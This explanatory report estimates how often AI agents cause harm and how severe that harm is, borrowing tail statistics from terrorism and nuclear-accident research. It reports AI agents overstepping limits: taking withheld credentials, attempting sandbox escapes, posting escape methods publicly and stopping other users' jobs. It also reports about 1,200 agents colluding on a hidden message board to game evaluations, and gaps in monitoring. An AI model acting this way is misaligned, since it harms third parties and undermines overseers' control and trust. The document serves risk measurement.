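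Even 0.8% of this sample is about 8,000 calls. For severe accidents, it matters most how many of those had no human involved, which could be anywhere from none to all of them because the percentages are separate. Humans had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on complex ones. Because the sample consists of single calls, it cannot show whether calls that each look harmless are harmful in combination.

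Anthropic measured running time in Claude Code, its coding agent, where it can follow a whole session. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds and barely changed. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

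The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. So the conditions an agent works under can change even if the model stays the same. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users was doubling. The new users may have lowered the figures, in which case experienced users could have been granting as much freedom as before.

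Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise over a similar range of experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic sees this as a move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. That seems a reasonable way to catch an agent that is slowly going wrong, but it gives much less protection against damage that takes one command, because the user sees the command only after it has run.

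Exposure to risk is also growing as agents are used more widely. In a later study of coding sessions, Anthropic reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. These figures don't measure harm, but they show that the conditions for a shift in the distribution of agents' actions are present, because agents are working unsupervised for longer and doing more of this work.

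### Whether failures become more erratic

An agent that works for longer may also fail in a different way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently, as if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or erratically. They ran each question at least 30 times (unless they noted otherwise) and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error consists of bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which changes between runs. *Incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 when a model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 when its mistakes are all inconsistent.

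One of their tests was SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, where they recorded which automatic checks the agent's code passed. If the code passes a check in 90% of runs, the error is 0.1. The bias² is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the incoherence is 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9. If the code never passes, the incoherence is 0. For a single pass-or-fail check, incoherence equals the pass rate, so an agent that improves on a hard check scores as more incoherent. Comparisons are therefore easiest to interpret between groups of runs with similar success rates.

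Hägele and colleagues compared runs of the same task, dividing them into those with more actions than the median and those with fewer. The two groups scored about the same, but the failures in the longer runs were clearly more erratic. They found the same pattern with longer reasoning on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A simpler analysis sorted the questions by how long models spent on them. In every setting, failures were more erratic on the questions that took longer, but those questions were also harder.

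Model size had no such clear effect. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly identical levels of incoherence, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget or combining several of their answers reduced incoherence.

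Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a bad goal. If they are right, repeating a task and comparing the results would expose many failures, since a second run would often go differently. But the comparison comes too late if the first run deletes a database. The evidence also comes from models released in 2025, and the errors are mostly wrong answers and failed checks, which may not follow the same pattern as dangerous actions.

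### Fewer reckless actions, with larger consequences

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic made the clearest claim that frequency and severity moved in opposite directions. It called the model its best-aligned and also its riskiest, and gave three reasons, each concerning a different factor in the expected-harm product. A misunderstanding can do more damage, especially with a model this good at cybersecurity, which raises severity. The model's methods are unfamiliar, so a casual check stops fewer mistakes. People also use the model more widely and with less supervision, which raises both exposure and severity. In its separate risk report, Anthropic confirmed that people used the model more autonomously than any earlier one.

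The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects to Anthropic's comparison of AI to a mountain guide, because climbers choose to go up the mountain, while most people are more like passengers on a plane with AI as its engine. The objection is fair about who bears the risk, but added danger could also outweigh added care when a skilled pilot flies a dangerous route.

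Anthropic measured how often models take destructive actions in two ways. One was a simulated test that put models halfway through a difficult job, under time pressure and with nobody to ask, where a destructive shortcut was tempting. Mythos Preview took a destructive action 0.3% of the time, the lowest rate of the five models and versions tested, which included Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

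Anthropic also took real coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive, cut each session off just before that point, and let both models choose the next action. Mythos Preview was destructive less often, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because it depended heavily on which model had produced the session. Both models were destructive less than half the time, even though one of them had acted destructively at the same point in the original session.

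Monitoring during training and internal use gave further rates, many of them for earlier versions of the model:

| Setting | Behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated job built to tempt the model | Destructive action | 0.3% of the time |
| Training | Gaining more access than intended when blocked | about 0.2% of episodes |
| Training | Trying to get round limits on internet access | about 0.05% of episodes |
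| Internal use | Trying to get round other restrictions | under 0.01% of completions |
| Internal use | Clearly dishonest behaviour | under 0.0002% of completions |

These rates are hard to compare because they have different denominators. The 0.3% applies only once a tempting situation has arisen. If one session in a hundred contained such a situation, the rate would be 3 in 100,000 sessions. The other rate is per completion, which is a single response by the model, and a long run can contain hundreds. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and completions were independent, a run of 200 would have about a 2% chance of at least one attempt to get round a restriction.

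The evidence on severity consists only of descriptions of incidents. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in its own use of the model, nearly all with earlier versions. One version was asked to stop a single evaluation job and stopped similar jobs for every user, despite warnings to be careful. Another published internal technical material on a public site against the user's wishes. In several cases the model obtained passwords or other credentials that the company had deliberately withheld. During a test that asked it to escape from a closed system, it also posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

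Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview takes reckless or destructive actions unusually rarely, but that the consequences tend to be more dramatic than with less capable models. The incidents partly support this, because even the versions that caused them were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. But Anthropic did not report losses on a common scale for the old and new models, or how many sessions the few dozen incidents came from. The company was also using the model more widely than its predecessors, which could explain part of the difference.

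Before the first internal release, Anthropic held the model back from its coding tools for 24 hours of checks. The most concerning behaviour did not appear in those checks and was found only by monitoring later use. This was partly because long sessions are hard to imitate, but many of the worst actions were also too rare to find without a large number of runs.

### Newer models that do less harm in the same situation

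More capable models can also be less harmful in a given situation. After four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during misconfigured security tests, Anthropic simulated the incidents to see what other models would do. In one simulation, the model had to find hidden information that it could get only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Claude Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

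In a second simulation, Anthropic gave the agent ordinary programming work that it could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
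| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Newer models did not do steadily better in the security exercise. Mythos 5 is an outlier, and both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did worse than the older Opus 4.6. Attempts to escape the sandbox mostly declined in newer models, down to none for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic described as the most capable model in another of its comparisons. So more capable models do not necessarily take harmful actions more often, and the direction of change depends on the situation.

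An overall assessment can hide this dependence on the situation. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had called the model's behaviour in tests roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but in the security exercise Mythos 5 was severely harmful about twice as often. The failure was also consistent. If we treat the 150 runs as repeats of one task, an act that occurs in 82% of them has an incoherence of only 0.18 on the measure of Hägele and colleagues. A model may fail rarely and unpredictably in most of its work but almost every time in one unusual situation.

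The simulations cannot measure how often agents take such actions in real use. An automated auditor built each scenario and tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates, and Anthropic does not know how often an impossible task with unclear permissions comes up in practice. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they may behave better on real systems. But during the real incident, Mythos 5 had also repeatedly stated, wrongly, that it was in a simulation.

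The test also gives every severely harmful run the same weight, whether the model deceived one person or broke into a company. We can therefore compare how often models acted in severely harmful ways, but not how harmful those actions were.

### Copies that do not fail independently

Companies often run many copies of an agent at once. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is strong evidence against the convenient assumption that each run is a separate draw from the same distribution. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how OpenAI's agents came to carry out the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, and they spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises.

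The agents were taking a security test in separate sandboxes. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), they found a universal way to cheat on it within four hours. From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and they spent days on ways to trick the scoring software. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the investigators reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

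The messages make it implausible that the agents acted independently, since they show agents passing on methods and working together. Information from one agent changed what the others were likely to do, and separate sandboxes did not prevent this because the agents had found a shared place to write. The number 700 does not by itself disprove independence, because if each of the 1,200 agents had decided alone and had a 58% chance of attacking, about 700 would have done so.

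People who test agents one at a time could underestimate the risk when agents can communicate. An isolated agent might almost never attack an outside company, but if agents share a message board, one agent's discovery could be enough to involve hundreds of them in an attack.

It also changes how much a large number of runs can teach. If every pair of runs has the same correlation ρ, then n runs give about as much information on the failure rate as

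n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. For 1,200 runs, a correlation of only 0.01 reduces this to about 92, and a correlation of 0.1 reduces it to 10. Nobody has estimated ρ for the agents in this incident. But for the question of how often a large group of agents attacks someone, July's events are much closer to one observation than to 1,200.

Agents can also make the same mistake without communicating. In one of the incidents behind Anthropic's simulations, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for the fictional target of their exercise. The runs shared a model, a task and a misleading company name, which is a common cause in the sense of the earlier risk models.

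A message board alone may not be enough to produce an attack. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face scenario, in which a model could find a board where other agents had left notes on how to carry out the attack. None of the eight production models carried it out. A variant of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had trained in settings that encouraged cheating for a higher score, did so in 38% of runs. The scenario was the same, so the difference probably came from the training. Copies of one model share their training, so if one copy is inclined to cheat, the others usually will be too. The simulation tested Anthropic's models, not OpenAI's, so it cannot establish why the real agents acted as they did.

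### Which factors have numbers

Researchers have measured which tools people install, how long turns last, what share of actions appear to be supervised and how often agents take some harmful actions in simulations. They have far less evidence about severity, mainly descriptions of incidents, and about dependence between agents, where they have only a few unusual events. None of these studies measures the probability of loss across the full range of sizes. Multiplying their results together wouldn't give it, because they come from different models, tasks and units of exposure. To see whether severe failures are growing faster than small ones, a company would have to record the loss from every run on one scale, before and after giving its agents more freedom.

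## Estimating large losses from the sizes of small ones

Suppose a company has such a record, with every loss in dollars and the number of runs. In a year of 100,000 runs, it had 100 losses above $1,000, the largest about $100,000. The company wants to know the chance of a loss above $10 million. That is about 100 times the largest loss in its record, so it has to extrapolate.

Insurers and hydrologists estimate extreme events with a standard method called *peaks over threshold*. Applied to losses, it fits a curve to those above a chosen threshold and extends the curve past the largest loss on record. It leaves out the small losses, which make up most of the record, because a curve fitted to every loss would mostly describe the $20 mistakes and could be badly wrong about the largest losses.

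### Fitting the tail

The usual curve is the *generalized Pareto distribution*. If u is the threshold and y is the amount by which a loss exceeds it, then

P(S > u + y, given S > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β is in dollars and sets the typical size of the excess. The shape ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets how slowly the tail falls. A theorem from the 1970s justifies the formula: for almost every distribution in common use, losses above a high enough threshold follow it closely, whatever the small losses look like. How high is high enough depends on the data. The method has five steps:

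1. Collect the losses on one scale, together with the exposure that produced them. The record must be complete above the threshold.
2. Choose the threshold. A low one admits ordinary losses that follow a different pattern, and a high one leaves too few losses to fit. A common test is to repeat the fit at several thresholds and look for a range in which the shape hardly changes.
3. Fit ξ and β by maximum likelihood, which means taking the values that make the recorded losses most probable.
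4. Check the fit. One way is to simulate many sets of losses from the fitted curve and see whether the real losses lie further from the curve than the simulated ones usually do.
5. Extrapolate, by multiplying the chance that a run exceeds the threshold by the chance that such a loss goes on to exceed the large value s:

P(S > s) = P(S > u) × (1 + ξ(s − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

If ξ is negative, no loss can exceed u − β/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and therefore thin. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with exponent a = 1/ξ, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail.

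The mean excess is β/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1. When ξ is 1 or more, which means an exponent of 1 or less, the mean is infinite. The average of the recorded losses then never converges, because a new largest loss occasionally pulls it up. No company can lose an infinite amount, so a real tail must end somewhere. But the expected harm then depends mainly on where it ends, and a record of much smaller losses contains almost no information about that.

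### How far an uncertain exponent spreads the answer

If the tail is an exact power law from the threshold upwards, the formula reduces to (u/s)^a, and the estimate of the exponent from n losses is

a = n / (sum of ln(s/u) over the n losses)

The standard error of the estimated exponent a is about a/√n, where n is the number of losses. Suppose we divide each of the company's 100 losses by the $1,000 threshold, and the natural logarithms of the results add up to 100. The estimated exponent is then 1.0, with a standard error of 0.1 and a 95% range of about 0.8 to 1.2. A loss of $10 million is 10,000 times the threshold.

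| Exponent | Chance that a loss above $1,000 exceeds $10 million | Average wait, at 100 losses above $1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 in 10,000 | 16 years |
| 1.0 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 years |
| 1.2 | 1.6 in 100,000 | 630 years |

The estimates at the two ends of the exponent's range differ by a factor of 40, although the exponent is known to within 20%. The company also cannot tell whether its expected loss is finite, because the range includes values above and below 1.

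The spread widens as the company extrapolates further. For a loss of $100,000, which is about the largest it has had, the same range of exponents gives estimates that differ by a factor of only 6. To narrow the spread to a factor of 6 at $10 million, the company would need data on 400 losses.

Even the factor of 40 is optimistic, because it depends on the tail being an exact power law. If the company fits ξ and β separately, the standard error of ξ is about 0.2 and the range at $10 million widens to a factor of several hundred. None of these ranges accounts for a change in the tail's shape beyond the data.

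### An attack as large as 11 September

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) examines whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were outliers among terrorist attacks. It uses a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. The attack on New York killed 2,749 people by the paper's figures, and the next largest, a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500.

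"Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events" fits a power law to attacks that killed at least ten people, leaving out the September 11 attack on New York, which killed 2,749. The probability that an attack kills at least a given number of people falls with an exponent of about 1.4. (The paper reports 2.4, the exponent for the probability density, which is one higher.) On average, an attack had about a 1 in 37,000 chance of killing 2,749 people or more, so the chance of at least one such attack among the 13,274 in the data was 30%.

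To measure the uncertainty, they used a *bootstrap*. They drew just over 13,000 attacks at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refitted the curve to them. They did this 10,000 times. They also tried two other heavy-tailed curves, because they could not determine with a statistical test which of the three fitted best.

| Curve for the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
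|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold chosen afresh each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

The choice of curve affects the estimate about as much as the randomness of the data does. All four estimates still support the conclusion that the attack was not a statistical outlier, which requires only a rough estimate.

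Forecasting was harder, and the results depended more on the assumed number of deadly attacks than on the choice of curve. For 2012 to 2021, the three curves gave a 4–12% chance of another such attack if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% if there were 2,000, and 64–94% if there were 10,000.

The journal published the paper with several responses. According to Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, the respondents questioned how to model extreme events and whether attacks are independent draws from one distribution. One response, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), objected to predicting rare events from past history alone.

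The paper's results partly support the objection to using a single distribution. Attacks in which attacker and target came from different countries made up 12% of the data and had an exponent of about 0.93, low enough for an infinite mean. When Clauset and Woodard allowed each type of weapon its own tail, the estimate rose to 56%, well above the 11–35% they give as their main result. They also point out that the database contains only attacks that happened, so the estimates assume that prevention works as well as it did in the past. A company's loss record likewise reflects both the agent and the barriers in place at the time.

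### Nuclear accidents and the largest events

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) studied 174 accidents at nuclear facilities from 1946 to 2014. They estimated the cost of each accident in 2013 dollars, including clean-up, evacuation, fines and $6 million for each death. They measured exposure by the number of reactors in operation. They set the threshold at $20 million because companies and newspapers report smaller accidents less reliably.

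For damage from nuclear accidents after 1980, the estimated power-law exponent is about 0.55, and it stays between 0.5 and 0.6 for damage thresholds from $20 million to $1 billion. When the exponent is below 1, the distribution's mean is infinite and one event can outweigh the rest of the record. The 2011 Fukushima accident accounts for about 60% of all the damage in the database.

To get a finite mean, Wheatley and colleagues had to assume a largest possible accident, and their estimate depends largely on that assumption. They put the average damage at about $1.5 billion a year if the largest possible accident is the size of Fukushima. If the maximum is ten times larger, their estimate rises to $5.5 billion, although an exponent of 0.55 gives closer to $4 billion.

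Wheatley and colleagues' comparison of nuclear accidents before and after 1980 offers evidence on whether failures can become rarer but worse. The number of accidents per reactor fell over the decades, and median damage among accidents above the threshold fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the tail became heavier, changing from an exponential falloff before 1980 to the power law afterwards. The researchers suggest that the reforms after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 prevented moderate accidents but not extreme ones.

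In this real example, the exponent changed while the record of ordinary accidents improved. The sample is small, with 44 accidents before 1980 and 59 after, and the heavier tail is due in large part to Chernobyl and Fukushima. Better reporting of small accidents could explain part of the fall in the median.

Wheatley and colleagues also argue that the largest accidents are larger than even this heavy tail predicts. They call these events *dragon-kings*, meaning they are too large to belong to the same distribution as the smaller ones. The evidence is best for radiation, where their data include 15 accidents above 3.5 on a logarithmic scale of the amount released. Four of these, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, lie close together between 7 and 8, far above the curve that fits the others. Adding a separate group for these four improved the fit significantly (p = 0.04).

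The evidence for dragon-kings is weaker when accidents are measured by damage in dollars. A test on the three most expensive accidents gave p-values of around 0.1, and the largest losses lay close to a power law. Wheatley and colleagues therefore kept a power law but lowered its exponent to 0.4 above $1.1 billion. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) applied further tests to both measures and also concluded that the largest accidents are dragon-kings.

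Four accidents out of 15 are not many, and the p-value of 0.04 is weaker evidence than it appears because the hypothesis came from seeing the cluster in the same data. The claim is physically plausible, since an accident can pass a point where operators lose control of it. If it is right, a distribution fitted to smaller accidents underestimates the largest ones, because those have separate causes.

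Some nuclear experts reject this approach. No two reactors are alike, and the industry changes its designs and procedures after every serious accident, so they see no fixed distribution to estimate. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns among clients who also learn from their losses. That is a fair answer for the frequency of moderate accidents, of which there are dozens, but much less convincing for their estimate of a 50% chance of another loss the size of Fukushima within 50 years. They acknowledge "tremendous estimation uncertainty", and their estimate of the annual loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded ranges from $54 billion to $332 billion, depending on the accident rate and on whether they include the dragon-king effect.

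### Whether AI incident records can support such a fit

The nuclear data had a price for each accident and a count of reactors. Public records of AI agents mostly have neither.

As of June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 21 from Anthropic's system cards, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 from anonymous companies. METR grades each incident on separate scales for *overreach* (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do) and *deception* (what it did to avoid detection). In 25 incidents the agent did both, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence.

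Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier. These scales are a sensible way to track how hard agents are becoming to control, but they are *ordinal*, meaning they put incidents in order without measuring the distance between them.

Ranking incidents into tiers does not give enough information to calculate an exponent. Suppose that each step up the scale cuts the number of incidents at or above that tier to a tenth. If each step also meant ten times the harm, the exponent would be 1. If it meant a hundred times the harm, the exponent would be 0.5 and the mean would be infinite. If it meant only twice the harm, the exponent would be 3.3 and the tail would be much thinner. The tiers are compatible with all three cases. They also do not measure harm, since an agent could hide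 its tracks very well without causing any financial loss.

The nuclear industry's official seven-level scale has the same problem. Each level should represent accidents about ten times as severe as the level below, but Wheatley and colleagues found that damage grew only about 2.7 times per level. On that trend, Fukushima would score between 10 and 11. Because the scale stops at 7, it doesn't show how large the worst accidents are, which is the most important information about the tail.

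The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database is smaller still. According to ITWeb, a South African technology news site, it has 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted files and databases, cyber intrusions, financial transactions and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. Even if every incident had a reliable dollar value above a common threshold, an estimated exponent of 1.0 would have a 95% range of about 0.6 to 1.4. Across that range, the estimated chance of a loss 10,000 times the threshold would vary by a factor of about 800.

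Larger collections exist, but many of their records can't be used to estimate losses. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gathered 487 records. Of these, 285 are vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, and only 5 of those involved actual harm. Among the records where a generative AI system itself acted, 81 involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues had a field for financial loss but left it out of their analysis because too few sources gave a figure. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, but these general databases cover AI of every kind, and the AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm.

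The details are not always reliable either. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, checked 253 agent incidents against the most detailed source they could find. They corrected the records of 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. Two records contradicted their sources. One of them said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster had investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. One wrong number among the largest losses could noticeably change the fitted exponent, whereas a few among thousands of small losses would have little effect.

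Selective reporting is a more serious problem, because more data would not fix it. Suppose the true exponent is 1.5, and the chance that an incident is reported publicly grows with the square root of the loss, so a loss 100 times larger is 10 times as likely to be reported. The public record would then have an exponent of 1.0. In general, if the chance of a report grows as s^b, the exponent in the record is a − b, and the tail looks heavier than it is. If companies instead keep their worst incidents quiet, the tail looks lighter. Both probably happen with AI agents, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

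The nuclear study could handle missing small accidents by raising its size threshold, but that works only if the record is complete above some size. METR's catalogue may not be, since METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. METR also chose its own 18 cases in the catalogue as the most interesting from a larger set that included over 100 successful attempts to cheat, and the number of cases from Anthropic, 21, reflects how much the company publishes as well as how its models behave.

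Recent incidents may also be missing because disclosure is slow. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security, which sells security for AI, found a median disclosure delay of 70 days across 59 incidents. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* repeats an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that AI developers and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases, many of them undisclosed. If that is roughly right, the public collections contain a tiny and unrepresentative share of what has happened.

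A fitted curve gives the chance that a loss above the threshold is very large. Turning this into a chance per run or per year also requires the number of runs that produced the losses, and Kumar and colleagues state that their registry does not have it. Wang and colleagues estimated how often agents make a mistake once they meet a hazard, by rebuilding incidents offline and running current models on them. Five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the hazard that the report blamed. But these rates, like those from Anthropic's simulations, apply only after an agent has met a hazard, such as a test suite connected to a live database, and nobody knows how often that happens in ordinary work.

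For now, public incident records can show what kinds of failure occur, but they can't be used to estimate the tail. A company's own logs are more promising because it can count its runs and value its losses consistently, but collecting enough losses would take too long. The acting agent described earlier has about ten $1,000 losses a year, so the company would need about a decade to collect 100 of them, and it would replace the model many times before then.

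Insurers could collect data faster by pooling claims from many companies. But the pool would mix agents with different tools and permissions, and the terrorism data show how much a mixture can hide. Tests are another way to get more data, because a developer can score thousands of a model's outputs in a day and extrapolate from those scores instead of from losses.

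## What a record without catastrophe shows

A company with no large losses has no data on them to fit a curve to. The acting agent makes 20,000 runs in its first two years, and there is a 67% chance that none of them does the $1 million damage. If the runs are independent and equally risky, the company can calculate exactly how much reassurance such a clean record gives, and it is usually less than the company would hope.

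### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a run ends in catastrophe. The chance that n runs all stay clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p rises. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. After 20,000 clean runs, the bound is about 1 in 6,700 per run, although the agent's true rate is 1 in 50,000. To support a claim of "less than one in a million", the company would need about three million clean runs, which would take 300 years at its present rate of use. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one of the n runs ended in catastrophe, the 3 would become 4.7 at 95% confidence.

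The 95% means that an agent with a p above the bound would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this agent's p is below the bound. Nor is the bound an estimate of p, which could be zero or close to the bound. If it is close to the bound, the next n runs have about a 95% chance of including a catastrophe. A catastrophe can therefore follow a clean year even if the agent hasn't changed.

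How much this matters depends on the target. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a target of one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and one per billion flight hours for aircraft. By the rule of three, the robot would have to handle 30,000 items without a failure, which a developer can feasibly test, but the aircraft would have to fly three billion hours without one.

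### Requirements that testing cannot reach

Two papers from 1993 examined this problem for software that people's lives depend on. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. The first failure would take 1.1 million years on average to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

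The number of hours a fleet flies justifies such a strict requirement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. The system is only one of many on board.

Extrapolating from how a program improves as developers fix its faults can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. The curve predicted that the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

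Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly over time because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, which leaves the rare ones. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they think only another long period of running without failures can give confidence that it hasn't.

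Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly and that developers can test much faster than real time. Agents have a similar advantage, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Three million runs of ten minutes each would take one copy 57 years, but 1,000 copies could finish them in three weeks. Developers can therefore test a short task for a failure rate of one in a million, if the tests are realistic and independent. Testing for a rate of one in a billion would take the same 1,000 copies 57 years.

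### How far a car must drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked the same question about self-driving cars for RAND, a research institute. They compared the cars with American drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table, which uses their formulas and their rates for human drivers, shows how many miles a car must drive without a failure to establish with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below the human rate. It also shows how many miles it would take to measure the car's rate to within 20% if it equals the human rate.

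| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Miles needed to measure the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. If the cars' death rate were 20% below human drivers', showing that they were safer would take roughly 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock point out that the safer the cars become, the harder it is to measure how safe they are. The safety of AI agents also becomes harder to measure as they become safer.

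A fleet's record therefore becomes informative about ordinary crashes first, then injuries, and deaths only much later. By 2015, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, two with injuries and none fatal. A comparison with human drivers suggested that the cars might have fewer crashes that only damaged property, but it was inconclusive about injuries and deaths. By 2020, the self-driving company Waymo had covered more than 20 million miles (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). Even if nobody died in 20 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

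### How much the answer depends on prior belief

Most people want to know how likely it is that the system is safe. The rule of three cannot provide that probability. Bayesian statistics can, but it needs a *prior*, which is what someone believed before seeing the data. People with different priors reach similar estimates after seeing many failures, but their beliefs may hardly change if they have seen none.

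Suppose the acting agent either has a flaw that causes a catastrophe once in 50,000 runs or has no such flaw and never causes one. Three people start with different beliefs about whether it has the flaw. The table shows what each should believe after two years without a catastrophe, and after 15, which is how long it would take to rule out a rate of 1 in 50,000 using the rule of three.

| Belief in the flaw at the start | After 20,000 clean runs | After 150,000 clean runs |
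|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 40% | 5% |
| 90% | 86% | 31% |

Two years without a catastrophe barely change anyone's mind, because a flawed agent would have a 67% chance of producing the same record. After 15 years without one, the sceptic still thinks there is nearly a one in three chance that the agent is flawed.

Real priors cover a range of possible rates. One way to represent ignorance is to treat every rate as equally likely, which gives the same 95% bound as the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini derived a simple forecast from this prior. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

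t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So the program has a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe for another period as long as its record, and a 9% chance of avoiding it for another period ten times as long. The chance is at least 95% only for periods up to one nineteenth as long as the record.

The Jeffreys prior is another way to represent ignorance, and some regulatory guidance recommends it. It gives more weight to low rates than a flat prior does, which lowers the bound from 3/n to about 1.9/n. Littlewood and Strigini also considered a prior meant to influence the result as little as possible, but with no failures on record, it doesn't produce a valid probability distribution.

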